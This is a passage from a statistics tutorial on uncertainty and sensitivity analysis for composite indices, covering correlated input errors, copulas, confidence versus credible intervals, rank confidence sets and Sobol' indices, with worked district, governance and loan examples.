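On the real loan data, assuming independence had a small effect, making the range between 3 per cent too wide and 1 per cent too narrow, depending on the model and the type of average. But the sign of a correlation could depend on how the inputs were disturbed. When the researchers swapped extreme values between applicants in one model's inputs, the errors in robustness and explainability had a correlation of −0.14. When they added random noise instead, it was +0.54. Nobody could have guessed these correlations from the names of the components. Pairing the draws takes no more runs than drawing them separately.

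The effect was larger for the product of two models' overall scores, which one might calculate for a chain of two AI agents. The models were tested on the same applicants, and their scores had a correlation of 0.71. The correct 95 per cent range for the product was 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gave 0.796 to 0.857, which is 24 per cent too narrow. If a regulator required at least 0.79, the narrower range would lie above the threshold, but the correct range would extend below it, so compliance would be uncertain.

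### Putting dependence into a simulation

For normal inputs, the computer can build correlated draws out of independent ones. Let z₁ and e be independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

z₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × e

has a correlation of ρ with z₁. In run 1 of the district example, hazard was 66.1, or 0.61 standard deviations above its mean, and exposure was 37.1, or 0.36 below. With a correlation of 0.5, the same random numbers give an exposure of 39.9, because the high hazard score pulls it up.

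The correlations must be consistent with one another. If hazard has a correlation of 0.9 with both exposure and vulnerability, the correlation between exposure and vulnerability must be at least 0.62. Ferson and colleagues report that early versions of @Risk, a widely used simulation program, did not check for this and would have produced nonsense from inconsistent correlations. Many programs also assume that inputs are independent unless the analyst enters correlations. Dakota, simulation software from Sandia National Laboratories, does this, according to the manual page for its *uncertain_correlation_matrix* setting.

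Without data on the errors, an analyst can ask an expert: "Suppose hazard turns out to be above your median. How likely is it that exposure is above your median too?" An answer of 50 per cent means no correlation, and for normal inputs an answer of two-thirds means a correlation of 0.5.

A correlation is only a summary, though, and it does not show whether inputs reach their extremes together. A copula describes the whole pattern of dependence, separately from the distributions of the individual inputs. Mathematically, it is the function C that joins them into one distribution:

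F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Each Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that input i is at most xᵢ. In each run, the computer draws a set of linked percentiles from the copula, then looks up the matching value in each input's distribution. Perrier uses this separation between the copula and the input distributions to model chains of human and AI tasks. A company that hands one task over to a robot can change that task's distribution and keep the copula, or change the copula if the robot's failures would spread to other tasks.

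The table below compares three common copulas with the same overall strength of dependence. (Kendall's rank correlation is one-third, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.5 for the Gaussian copula.)

| Copula | Chance that exposure is in its top 1 per cent when hazard is |
|---|---|
| Clayton, which links low values most closely | 2 per cent |
| Gaussian, which the formula for z₂ produces | 13 per cent |
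| Gumbel, which links high values most closely | 42 per cent |

An analyst who enters a correlation and runs the simulation has usually chosen the Gaussian copula without knowing it. Data from ordinary years may not show that this choice is wrong. De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026), in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*, studied losses that follow a known copula except in rare bad events, when all of them are high at once. They proved that even a small departure from a Gaussian model can permit the worst possible losses at a sufficiently extreme level. To rule this out for a set of loans, a bank would need records of many borrowers defaulting together, and such defaults are rare.

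Modelling the common cause itself is often better. If a census error affects both exposure and vulnerability, the analyst can draw the error once per run and use it in both. If a dam failure would raise all three scores, the analyst can have the dam fail in, say, 1 per cent of runs and draw the scores from different distributions in those runs. Experts can discuss how likely a dam is to fail more easily than they can choose between Gumbel and Clayton copulas, and the analyst can see from the model which problem to fix. This works only for causes that the analyst has thought of, and Ferson and Hajagos (2006), in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models*, consider the approach impractical in many cases.

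### When the dependence is unknown

Inputs may be dependent even when there is no evidence either way, yet analysts often assume independence in such cases. An easy alternative is to run a stress test by repeating the simulation with correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For the district, the chance of exceeding the threshold is then 1.3, 5.2 and 8.9 per cent respectively.

Some patterns of dependence put the index above 70 more often than perfect correlation does. With perfect correlation, all three inputs reach their highest values in the same few runs, and the index goes far above 70. If the high values were spread over more runs, each could pass 70 by a small margin. Suppose all three inputs are in the top 18 per cent of their distributions in the same runs, but within those runs the highest hazard scores occur with the lowest exposure and vulnerability scores. The index then exceeds 70 in about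 18 per cent of runs, twice as often as with perfect correlation. Ferson and Hajagos warn for this reason that varying a correlation, even from −1 to +1, does not show the full range of possible results.

A bound that holds for every kind of dependence can be worked out as follows:

1. Suppose the index exceeds 70 in a share q of runs. Its average in those runs must then be above 70.
2. No input can have a higher average in those runs than in the share q of runs where that input is highest.
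3. With the district's weights, these highest possible averages add up to more than 70 only if q is below about 22 per cent.

The worst case therefore lies between 18 and 22 per cent. Finding its exact value is harder, and *The upper copula capacity* (2026) describes such calculations as difficult in general. At the other extreme, the three errors could cancel out completely, leaving the index at 56 in every run and the chance at zero.

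Bounds of 0 and 22 per cent require no assumption about dependence, but they may be too wide to guide a decision. Planning for the worst dependence can also waste information. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a person who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result uses only one source.

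Partial knowledge can narrow the bounds, but only if it concerns the right part of the distribution. A limit on the overall correlation may not help much. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) cites a finding that, for the sum of two losses, such a limit hardly changes the worst-case value at risk, the loss exceeded with a given small probability. Knowing the causes helps more. If the district's analysts are confident that the shared causes push all three errors in the same direction, and have reason to accept a Gaussian copula, the chance of exceeding 70 lies between 1.3 and 8.9 per cent.

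## What a 90 per cent range claims

An analyst who ignores shared errors gets a 90 per cent range that is too narrow, meaning it misses the true value more than one time in ten. That criticism makes sense only if the range is meant to contain a true value, and many published ranges are not. Statisticians, index builders and climate scientists use the word "confidence" for at least five different things.

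| What people call confidence | What the 90 per cent is a percentage of | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist confidence interval | Repeated samples, each with its own range | True values outside far more than one range in ten |
| Bayesian credible interval | The analyst's probability, given the data and a starting belief | Too many misses over many cases, or evidence against the starting belief |
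| Percentile range from simulated expert judgement | Runs of the simulation | Too many misses, for the index or for its inputs |
| Robustness range | Runs with different weights and methods | No measurement, only an error in the calculation |
| Grade of evidence | Nothing, because the grade is a word | Later research that contradicts the finding |

### Repeated surveys and degrees of belief

In the earlier vaccination example, a survey of 400 children gave an estimate of 75 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 71.4 to 78.6. If this range is read as a frequentist confidence interval, the 90 per cent describes the method used to calculate it. Were teams to repeat the survey many times and calculate a new range each time, about 90 per cent of the ranges would contain the true rate. The theory gives no probability that the one range the team calculated contains the true rate, because that rate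 is fixed and either lies inside the range or does not.

As with experts' test questions, one miss is therefore weak evidence against the method, but full counts in many districts could show that the ranges miss too often.

Most officials want to know the probability that the true rate lies between two figures. A Bayesian credible interval gives this probability, but it needs a starting belief, called a prior. Suppose rates in neighbouring districts average 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the analyst expects this district to be similar. Combining that belief with the survey, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives an estimate of 76.7 per cent and a range of 73.8 to 79.6. The 90 per cent is now the analyst's own probability, and a colleague with a different prior would get a different range from the same survey of 400 children. Full counts can test these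 ranges too, and if too many fell outside, the prior or the assumptions about the survey would be wrong.

Some published indices do not fit either definition neatly. According to Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note*, the Corruption Perceptions Index averages the scores from at least three sources per country and bases its margin on the variation between them. A frequentist reading of that margin relies on imaginary repeated samples, because nobody drew the sources at random from a larger set. Three scores are also too few to estimate the spread well. With three sources, the usual margin of 1.645 standard errors would give only 76 per cent coverage, even if the errors were independent and normal.

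### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank takes the margins for its governance indicators from an explicit model of measurement error. The current method dates from December 2025, and the data now run to 2025, according to the World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026). Jiang and colleagues combine 35 surveys and expert assessments into six separate scores for more than 200 economies, each on a scale from 0 to 100. For each source, the model is

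reading = α + β(g + ε)

Here g is the country's true level of governance and ε is the source's error. The constants α and β convert the source's scale to a common one. The model assumes that g follows a bell curve across countries with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are independent. If σ is the standard deviation of a source's error, the remaining uncertainty about a country is

standard deviation of g = 1 / √(1 + 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²)

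If every σ is 1, this standard deviation is 0.71 with one source, 0.41 with five and 0.32 with nine. A typical country's score uses about nine sources. Jiang and colleagues assign a 90 per cent probability that the true level lies within 1.64 standard deviations of the estimate.

The result is a Bayesian credible interval, although it is labelled a confidence interval. The 1 under the square root comes from the prior, an assumed bell curve of countries, which also pulls every estimate towards the global average. If a country's only source has a σ of 1 and puts it 2 units above the average, the model's estimate is 1 unit above.

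The 90 per cent figure is then correct on average over all countries, but not for each one. For a country whose true level is exactly average, the range from one such source would contain the truth 98 per cent of the time. For a country 2 units above the average, this falls to 63 per cent. With nine sources, the figures are 92 and 85 per cent. Users should be most careful with an unusually well or badly governed country that few sources cover.

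In the model, g is the unobservable level on which an unlimited number of similar, independent sources would converge, so the range describes what such sources have in common.

Analysts can still test parts of the model. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores 35 times, leaving out one source each time, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 to 1.00. This shows that no single source drives the results, but it does little to test whether the ranges are wide enough. A stricter test would be to predict each omitted reading from the other sources and count how often the reading fell inside its predicted 90 per cent range.

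The ranges for the global averages instead show how much each average depends on which economies are in the data. To obtain them, Jiang and colleagues remove a random tenth of the economies, recalculate the average, repeat this 1,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles. An ordinary bootstrap would give a range about three times as wide, and neither method allows for errors that the sources share. The ranges alone do not establish the conclusion Jiang and colleagues draw from them, that regulatory quality has improved worldwide since 1996, although it may be true.

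### Percentages of runs

A 90 per cent Monte Carlo range contains 90 per cent of the simulation runs. That figure is also a probability about the world only if the input distributions, the dependence between them and the formula are all sound.

The district's risk index has a range of 45.6 to 66.4. Suppose experts supplied all three inputs, and their 90 per cent ranges contain the true value only half the time. If the errors are independent and normal, the index range will also contain the true value only half the time. Averaging does not correct the overconfidence, because each input's standard deviation is too small by the same factor, which makes the index's standard deviation too small by that factor as well. The analyst can use test questions to detect the experts' overconfidence without knowing the district's true risk.

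There is nothing of this kind to discover with a robustness range. In *JRC Statistical Audit of Commitment to Reducing Inequality Index*, Saisana and d'Hombres examined Oxfam's 2017 ranking of 152 countries by their policies on public spending, tax and labour. They recalculated the ranking 4,000 times, varying the weight of each policy area between 25 and 42 per cent and using two treatments of missing data and two aggregation formulas. They assumed that the data contained no errors. As in the Global Innovation Index audit, they call the middle 90 per cent of the resulting ranks a confidence interval.

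Georgia ranks 89th in Oxfam's table, but its median rank is 125th and its range is 74th to 144th. The auditors combined two treatments of missing data with two formulas and ran each of the four combinations 1,000 times. One combination is Oxfam's own. When the weights are equal, each of the other three moves Georgia down by at least 20 places. The median is lower than Oxfam's rank because those three combinations make up three quarters of the runs. Surveying Georgia's policies could not prove either rank wrong.

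Saisana and d'Hombres report that every published rank lay inside its range. A published rank could hardly fall outside, because Oxfam's method supplied a quarter of the runs and its weights were at the centre of the draws, so the result does not measure coverage. Saisana and d'Hombres also point out that very narrow ranges would have been undesirable, because such ranges would have meant that the three policy areas were redundant.

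An index builder can show how a choice of method affects scores without using a percentage. *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) scores 28 European countries on recycling and other parts of the circular economy. The upper end of each country's interval is the average of its scores on four dimensions, and the lower end is its worst score. A wide interval therefore reflects uneven performance across the dimensions, not sampling error.

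### Confidence as a grade of evidence

The United Nations climate panel (IPCC) grades its confidence in a finding on a five-level scale, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement among experts. In its 2007 report, "very high confidence" meant at least nine chances in ten of being correct. The panel has since separated confidence from probability, which it expresses in terms such as "very likely" for 90 per cent or more, but many readers still confuse the two.

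The panel's 2021 report uses both scales for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 90 per cent range is 2 to 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end. The grades imply that new research is more likely to move the upper end. One measurement cannot refute a grade, but a historian could check over several reports whether high-confidence findings had lasted better than medium-confidence ones.

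### Forecasts that someone can score

Forecast ranges are the easiest to test, because the true value eventually becomes known. Suppose an agency gives a 90 per cent range of 100 to 300 for the number of homes that floods will damage next year. If the number is 320, the agency may have been unlucky. If it is 5,000, the agency should look for a mistake in its model, even though each result counts as one miss.

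Coverage alone is also a poor way to judge a forecaster. An agency could achieve 90 per cent coverage over ten years by forecasting "zero to ten million homes" nine times and an impossible number once. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses:

score = width + 20 × distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range

A 90 per cent range can be scored by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. If the outcome is 250, a range of 100 to 300 scores 200, and a more cautious range of 50 to 400 scores 350. If the outcome is 320, the first range scores 600 because it misses by 20, and the second still scores 350. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the 5th and 95th percentiles that they actually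 believe.

The builders of an index can test a range for its future score even when the concept it measures, such as wellbeing, has no true value to check against. They fix the formula and publish a range for the score it will give once the statistical office has finished revising its figures. They can then check whether the final score falls within that range. This test covers errors in the first data that the revision corrects, but not errors that survive it.

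### Comparing two scores

Many readers use ranges to decide whether two countries or districts really differ. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* treats a difference as not statistically significant if the two confidence intervals overlap. This rule of thumb is too strict and can hide useful information.

Suppose one district scores 56 and another 60, each with a standard deviation of 6.3. Their 90 per cent ranges are 45.6 to 66.4 and 49.6 to 70.4, which overlap almost completely. The comparison depends on the uncertainty in the difference:

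standard deviation of the difference = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two scores.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the difference | 90 per cent range of the difference | Probability that the second district is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | −10.7 to 18.7 | 67 per cent |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | −6.4 to 14.4 | 74 per cent |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.6 to 8.6 | 92 per cent |

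The separate ranges are the same in all three rows, so readers cannot tell from them whether the probability is 67 or 92 per cent. Analysts who simulate the districts together can publish that probability alongside the ranges.

The overlap rule is too strict even when errors are independent. It adds the two margins, so these districts' scores would have to differ by 20.7 points before their ranges separated. But independent errors partly cancel, so the 90 per cent margin for the difference is only 14.7 points. If the second district scored 72, its range would still overlap the first district's, yet there would be a 96 per cent probability that it was the higher of the two. When the errors are equal and independent and the ranges just touch, that probability is 99 per cent.

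The rule works in one direction. If the errors are normal and two 90 per cent ranges do not overlap, the difference exceeds its own 90 per cent margin whatever the correlation. A publisher who expects readers to compare ranges by eye could print 76 per cent ranges instead, here 56 ± 7.3 and 60 ± 7.3. When the errors are independent and equally large, these ranges stop overlapping at about the point where the difference exceeds its 90 per cent margin.

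More than 60 per cent of country pairs in the 2024 governance scores have ranges that do not overlap. The share varies from 55 per cent for political stability to 69 per cent for the rule of law and for voice and accountability. If scores follow a bell curve and errors are independent and equally large, testing the differences directly would distinguish about 71 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent have ranges that do not overlap.

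Jiang and colleagues apply the same rule to changes over time. Between 2004 and 2024, 54 per cent of the scores rose and 46 per cent fell, but only about 7 per cent rose and 6 per cent fell by enough that the two years' ranges did not overlap. The rule may again be too strict, because a source that overrated a country in 2004 may still have overrated it in 2024. Such errors cancel when the two years are compared, so more of the changes may be real than the ranges suggest.

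### Ranks and whole rankings

Ranks are most uncertain in the middle of a table because most units are there. Suppose 100 countries have scores in a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and every score has a margin of 5 points. About 26 countries lie within 5 points of a score of 50, but only about four lie within 5 points of a score of 80, so a country at 50 could move many more places. The same crowding affects robustness ranges. In the audit of Oxfam's index, Sweden ranks 1st with a range of 1st to 2nd, Guinea 52nd with a range of 40th to 107th, and Timor-Leste 150th with a range of 142nd to 150th.

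The 90 per cent applies to each range separately, not to the table as a whole. If 50 districts each have a correct 90 per cent range and the errors are independent, about five ranges will miss the true value. All 50 will contain it only 0.5 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, the analyst would have to widen each margin from 1.645 to about 3.08 standard deviations.

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) develops ranges for ranks that deal with this problem. A parent asking about one neighbourhood needs a marginal confidence set, which contains the true rank of one chosen unit with the stated probability. A newspaper printing the whole table needs simultaneous confidence sets, which contain the true ranks of all units at once with that probability.

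Their introductory example ranks five American commuting zones (areas within which most people live and work) by upward mobility, a measure of how well children do compared with their parents.

| Zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95 per cent confidence set for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
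| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

The set for Trenton comes from four steps:

1. Calculate the difference between Trenton and each of the other four zones.
2. Put a range around each difference, wide enough that all four ranges are right together in at least 95 per cent of samples.
3. Count the zones that are clearly better (only Linton) and clearly worse (only Albany).
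4. With one zone above it and one below it, Trenton must rank between 2nd and 4th.

The simultaneous sets require ranges for the differences between all pairs of zones. These sets are usually wider, but here they are the same. A unit's rank depends on the errors in other units' estimates as well as its own. Albany has the most precise estimate but might still rank 4th, because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise.

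Mogstad and colleagues applied the method to PISA, the OECD's international school tests, and found it fairly certain which countries ranked at the top and bottom. The ranking of the 50 most populous commuting zones by mobility was also quite precise, but rankings of all zones, of counties and of smaller neighbourhoods were much less informative. In an experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers helped low-income families move to "high-mobility" neighbourhoods, defined as the top third by estimated mobility. Mogstad and colleagues showed that a neighbourhood could have received that label through statistical error alone.

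They also warn against the usual bootstrap for ranks, which PISA has used to report a "range of ranks". With more than two units, its coverage can fall below the nominal level, and it performs badly when true values are close together. Monte Carlo users face the same problem when they rank all units in every run and take percentiles. Suppose 50 districts have almost equal true scores and equally large errors, and the truly best district gets an average estimate. Errors have already spread out the other districts' estimates, and the simulation then adds more errors of the same size. The best district's simulated 90 per cent range runs from about 7th to 44th place, which excludes its true rank of 1st.

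With the method of Mogstad and colleagues, most samples of these 50 districts would show no clear differences, so every district would get a range of 1st to 50th. Analysts can calculate such ranges with csranks, a free program listed on RDocumentation. It takes the scores and their covariance matrix, so it can allow for errors that the districts share.

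## Finding which inputs make the range wide

An official who gets a range of 1st to 50th for every district will want to know what would narrow it. Sensitivity analysis shows this by dividing the variance of the simulated results (the square of their standard deviation) among the uncertain inputs. Each input's share is its sensitivity index.

Index builders often skip this step. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* (McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 325 papers that each built a composite measure of healthcare quality. Only 64 contained a reasonably thorough analysis of uncertainty or sensitivity.

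### The share of a single input

Suppose the analysts of the example district learned that its true hazard score was 70. The index would then average 61 over the remaining uncertainty, compared with 51 if hazard were 50. The first-order sensitivity index measures how much these averages vary, as a share of the total variance:

S = V[E(Y | X)] / V(Y)

Here Y is the result, X is the input, E is an average over all the other inputs, and V is a variance. The index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if the analysts learned the true value of X.

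In a weighted sum of independent inputs, each input contributes (weight × standard deviation)² to the variance. The district's three inputs contribute 25, 5.76 and 9, for a total variance of 39.76.

| Input | Weight | Standard deviation | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.5 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Exposure | 0.3 | 8 | 0.14 |
| Vulnerability | 0.2 | 15 | 0.23 |

Vulnerability widens the range more than exposure does, despite its smaller weight, because the analysts know it much less precisely. Anyone who used the weights to decide which score to estimate more precisely first would wrongly put exposure ahead of vulnerability.

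The index measures an input's share of the variance, not of the width of the range. Perfect knowledge of hazard would remove 63 per cent of the variance but narrow the 90 per cent range by only 39 per cent, from 20.7 points to 12.6, because the width depends on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

### Interactions

The district's three sensitivity indices add up to 1 because the composite is a weighted sum, in which a ten-point rise in hazard always adds five points. In a product, the same rise adds more when exposure is high. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and some of the variance then comes from the two acting together.

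The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' showed that, for independent inputs, the variance splits exactly into such pieces:

V(Y) = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

The first sum contains a term for each input alone and the second a term for each pair, and so on up to all k inputs together. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, point out that a model with 10 inputs has 1,023 terms, 45 of them for pairs. Analysts therefore usually calculate only one more figure for each input, the total sensitivity index, which adds every interaction involving that input to its first-order index:

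T = E[V(Y | all inputs except X)] / V(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analysts knew everything except X.

An input can have a first-order index of zero and still affect the result. Suppose an index is w × hazard + (1 − w) × exposure, where both scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the weight w varies between 0.3 and 0.7. The average result is 50 for every weight, so the first-order index of w is zero. But the weight changes the result in runs where hazard and exposure differ, and its total index is 0.05. Before fixing an input at one value, an analyst should therefore check that its total index is close to zero.

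The formula affects the shares as well. Earlier, the district's analysts also tried multiplying the three scores. With the same input distributions, the product gives these results:

| Input | Weighted sum, first-order and total | Product, first-order | Product, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Exposure | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Vulnerability | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Hazard is the most important input when the index is a sum but the least important when it is a product. An input's importance in a product depends on its uncertainty relative to its mean, and hazard has the smallest relative uncertainty. Interactions between inputs account for only 4 per cent of the product's variance.

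A computer can estimate the total index from pairs of runs that differ in one input. In run 1 of the district example, hazard was 66.1 and the index was 55.9. Replacing only the hazard score with the 48.9 from run 2 lowers the index to 47.3. Half the square of the difference is 37. Over thousands of such pairs, this value averages about 25, which is hazard's part of the variance. The COINr manual's design takes N × (k + 2) runs for N starting points and k inputs, so the district's three inputs would need 50,000 runs with 10,000 starting points.

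According to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022), a gap between an input's two indices shows that it interacts with other inputs, but not which ones. To identify them, the analyst has to calculate the interaction terms for pairs of inputs.

### Why changing one input at a time is not enough

Many analysts use a simpler method, moving one input at a time to a low and then a high value while holding the others at their best estimates. In the district example, raising hazard alone to its 95th percentile gives an index of 64.2. Doing the same for exposure gives 59.9, and for vulnerability 60.9. An official could conclude from these figures that the index will not reach the threshold of 70, although it does in 1.3 per cent of runs.

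The method misses such runs because they usually need two or three high scores at once. If the output is the label "red" rather than the score, the first-order indices are only about 0.2 for hazard, 0.03 for vulnerability and 0.02 for exposure, while the total indices are about 0.9, 0.65 and 0.5 respectively. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from interactions. These come entirely from the threshold, because the index itself is a weighted sum. Ranks can behave the same way.

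Changing one input at a time covers even less of what could happen when there are more inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, represent the possible combinations of inputs as a cube with the best estimates at its centre. The combinations tested this way all lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs but only a quarter of one per cent with ten, so almost all the combinations are then in the corners, where several inputs are extreme.

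Saltelli and colleagues then reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. About a third varied one input at a time, which is adequate only for linear models, and fewer than one in ten used a model that was clearly linear. A weighted average with fixed weights is linear, so the method is adequate for its score.

Leaving out one indicator at a time has similar limits. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reports that removing the most influential indicator, the share of low-carbon energy, moves countries by a combined 34 places, an average of about a quarter of a place across 135 countries. This suggests that no single indicator drives the ranking, but the test cannot show what would happen if the builders dropped several indicators or also changed the type of average.

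### Varying all the choices at once

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed this kind of analysis for composite indices in 2005 and tested it on the Technology Achievement Index. According to *Ratings and Rankings*, the analyst must model every source of uncertainty explicitly, for example by varying the weights, the type of average and the method of filling gaps. *Ratings and Rankings* offers a simpler measure, which applies the first-order formula to the differences between published scores. This measure shows which indicators determine the order, but not how much the order depends on the builders' choices.

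These choices are likely to interact when they all vary together. Suppose experts weight the indicators by two methods, distributing a budget of points and comparing the indicators two at a time. The same expert may give patents a high weight by the first method and a lower one by the second, so the effect of choosing that expert depends on the method.

If the first-order indices in such a simulation added up to 0.6, interactions between inputs would account for the other 40 per cent of the variance. Changing one input at a time could not reveal these interactions. Each interaction involves at least two inputs and counts towards the total index of each, so the total indices would add up to at least 1.4.

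An analyst who varies only the index builders' choices and treats the data as error-free can compare those choices but cannot learn whether better data would change the order.

### Shares depend on the width of the inputs

In *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index*, Bouka and Moulaye Ismail (2026) included errors in the data as well. They ranked 185 economies by how easily a disruption could cut them off from container shipping. The index is a plain average of three components: poor overall connections, weak links with individual partner countries, and dependence on few ports. In 1,000 runs, they varied the weights, the data and the normalisation together. The 95 per cent range of an economy's rank was 12.2 places wide on average and 37 at most.

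Bouka and Moulaye Ismail attribute 83 per cent of the uncertainty in the ranks to the weights, 16 per cent to noise in the data and less than 1 per cent to the normalisation. These shares largely follow from how far each input was allowed to vary. They drew weights with a standard deviation of about 18 per cent of the official value, but changed the data by at most 5 per cent in either direction, a standard deviation of about 3 per cent. The weights therefore varied about six times as much as the data, so the shares don't establish that the shipping data are good enough or that the weights are the real problem.

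Variance grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a modest change to these settings can reverse the result. If the ranks respond roughly in proportion to errors in the data, raising the maximum error from 5 to 15 per cent would increase the data's share from 16 to about 64 per cent and cut the weights' share to about 36. Bouka and Moulaye Ismail give no evidence about the accuracy of the shipping data to justify the 5 per cent limit, so the split between weights and data is mainly an assumption.

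The small share for normalisation has a similar explanation. The simulation switched between ranking each figure against all years and ranking it within its own year. These two methods give almost identical orders (rank correlation 0.999). In a separate test, min-max normalisation changed the order more (0.971), but the simulation did not include it.

An input can also account for a large share of the variation when the total variation is small. The rankings from the runs had an average correlation of 0.997 with the published ranking, so even the weights rarely moved an economy far. Singapore is an exception, ranking 43rd, give or take 15 places. It has excellent connections but depends on a single port, so its position varies with the weight on port concentration.

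The choice of alternatives had the opposite effect on a food index. *Developing the Sus-Health Index* (Grigoriadis, Livingstone and colleagues, 2025) combined nutrition and environmental impact in one score and ranked 29 foods. Its 10,000 runs varied the weights by up to 25 per cent and switched between arithmetic and geometric averages and between min-max scaling and z-scores. The type of average mattered most, then the normalisation, and the weights least. The weights varied nearly as much as in the maritime study, but this simulation also included much bigger changes of method. The maritime simulation used an arithmetic average in every run, so the type of average could not have contributed to the width of its range.

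One questionable option probably dominates an example in the COINr manual. *Sensitivity analysis* measures the average change in rank of 51 Asian and European countries in an index. Normalisation has a first-order sensitivity index of 0.54 and a total sensitivity index of 0.80, while the method of filling in missing data has almost no effect. The manual suggests that normalisation matters so much because one of its three options replaces every figure with a rank, which discards the size of the differences between countries. If the builders would never accept that option, they should remove it and recalculate the sensitivity indices.

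The manual also gives ranges for the sensitivity indices. The first-order index for normalisation has a very wide 90 per cent range, from 0.30 to 0.77. The weights have a first-order index of 0.23 and a total index of 0.17. For independent inputs, the total index cannot be smaller than the first-order index, so this must be a sampling error that more runs would correct.

### Checking whether the order holds

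Analysts can test whether an input remains the most important under different assumptions. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) notes that the ranking of the inputs may be stable even when their indices are not. Under the strict test in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018), an input is robustly the most important if its lowest index across all the distributions considered is above the highest index of every other input.

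Suppose the district's analysts think the standard deviation of hazard could be anywhere from 8 to 12, and that of vulnerability from 12 to 18. Hazard's index is then at least 0.46 and vulnerability's at most 0.37, so the analysts can say that hazard matters more. If the standard deviation of hazard could be as low as 6, its index could fall to 0.32 while vulnerability's rose to 0.47, and the analysts could no longer say which matters more.

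Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may understate the uncertainty of the inputs to avoid an embarrassingly wide result, and recommend checking for this. A reader should look for the width given to each input, and the reason for it, before looking at the shares.

### When inputs share errors

The inputs must also be independent for the variance to divide neatly among them. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use the text units that AI companies charge for, gives an example with correlated inputs. It examines differences between organisations rather than the uncertainty of one score, but the mathematics is the same. One metric had a first-order index of 0.69, higher than its total index of 0.48. The paper attributes this to a correlation of −0.30 with another metric and advises readers to treat the indices as approximate.

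In the district example, correlated errors can push the total indices below the first-order indices. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the first-order indices are 0.80 for hazard, 0.55 for exposure and 0.61 for vulnerability, which add up to almost 2. The total indices are only 0.23, 0.05 and 0.08. Hazard has a high first-order index because learning its true score also reduces uncertainty about the other two. Its total index is low because, once the other two are known, they partly predict hazard and leave little uncertainty.

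The first-order index can still help analysts decide which data to buy in this case, because it remains the expected reduction in variance from learning one input. But they should not present the indices as shares that add up to the total variance.

### Where better data would help

According to the position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis*, one of the main uses of these methods is to find where new data would reduce uncertainty most. In the district, hazard is the obvious input to study. Halving its standard deviation would remove 47 per cent of the variance, compared with 17 per cent for vulnerability and 11 per cent for exposure.

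Cost can change which input is best to study first. If the hazard study costs €300,000 and a household survey on vulnerability costs €60,000, the survey removes nearly twice as much variance per euro. The order also changes after each study. Once the hazard study is complete, vulnerability accounts for 43 per cent of the remaining variance and hazard for 30 per cent.

These savings depend on the uncertainty coming from ignorance, which a study can reduce, rather than from variability. A sensitivity index does not distinguish between the two, so analysts have to separate them when they set up the inputs.

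No study can reduce the part of the variance that comes from value judgements. If the maritime shares are taken at face value, perfect shipping data would remove about a sixth of the uncertainty in the ranks, and the rest would remain until people agreed on how much port concentration should count. When the weights account for a large share of the variance, builders therefore have a reason to discuss what should count, or to publish the ranking under each competing weighting. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues found that, for their ten invented countries, weights based on value judgements moved the ranks about as much as the choice of average did. When a ranking is that sensitive, they advise builders to ask whether a single index is justified and to publish the separate indicators beside it.

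## Using the range in risk decisions

Better data is worth buying only if it could change a decision. To find out, a risk manager has to use the simulated distribution to make a specific choice, such as whether to install pumps or how much money to hold in reserve. The 90 per cent range alone is rarely enough to make that choice, because most decisions depend on some other feature of the distribution.

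### Reading the distribution

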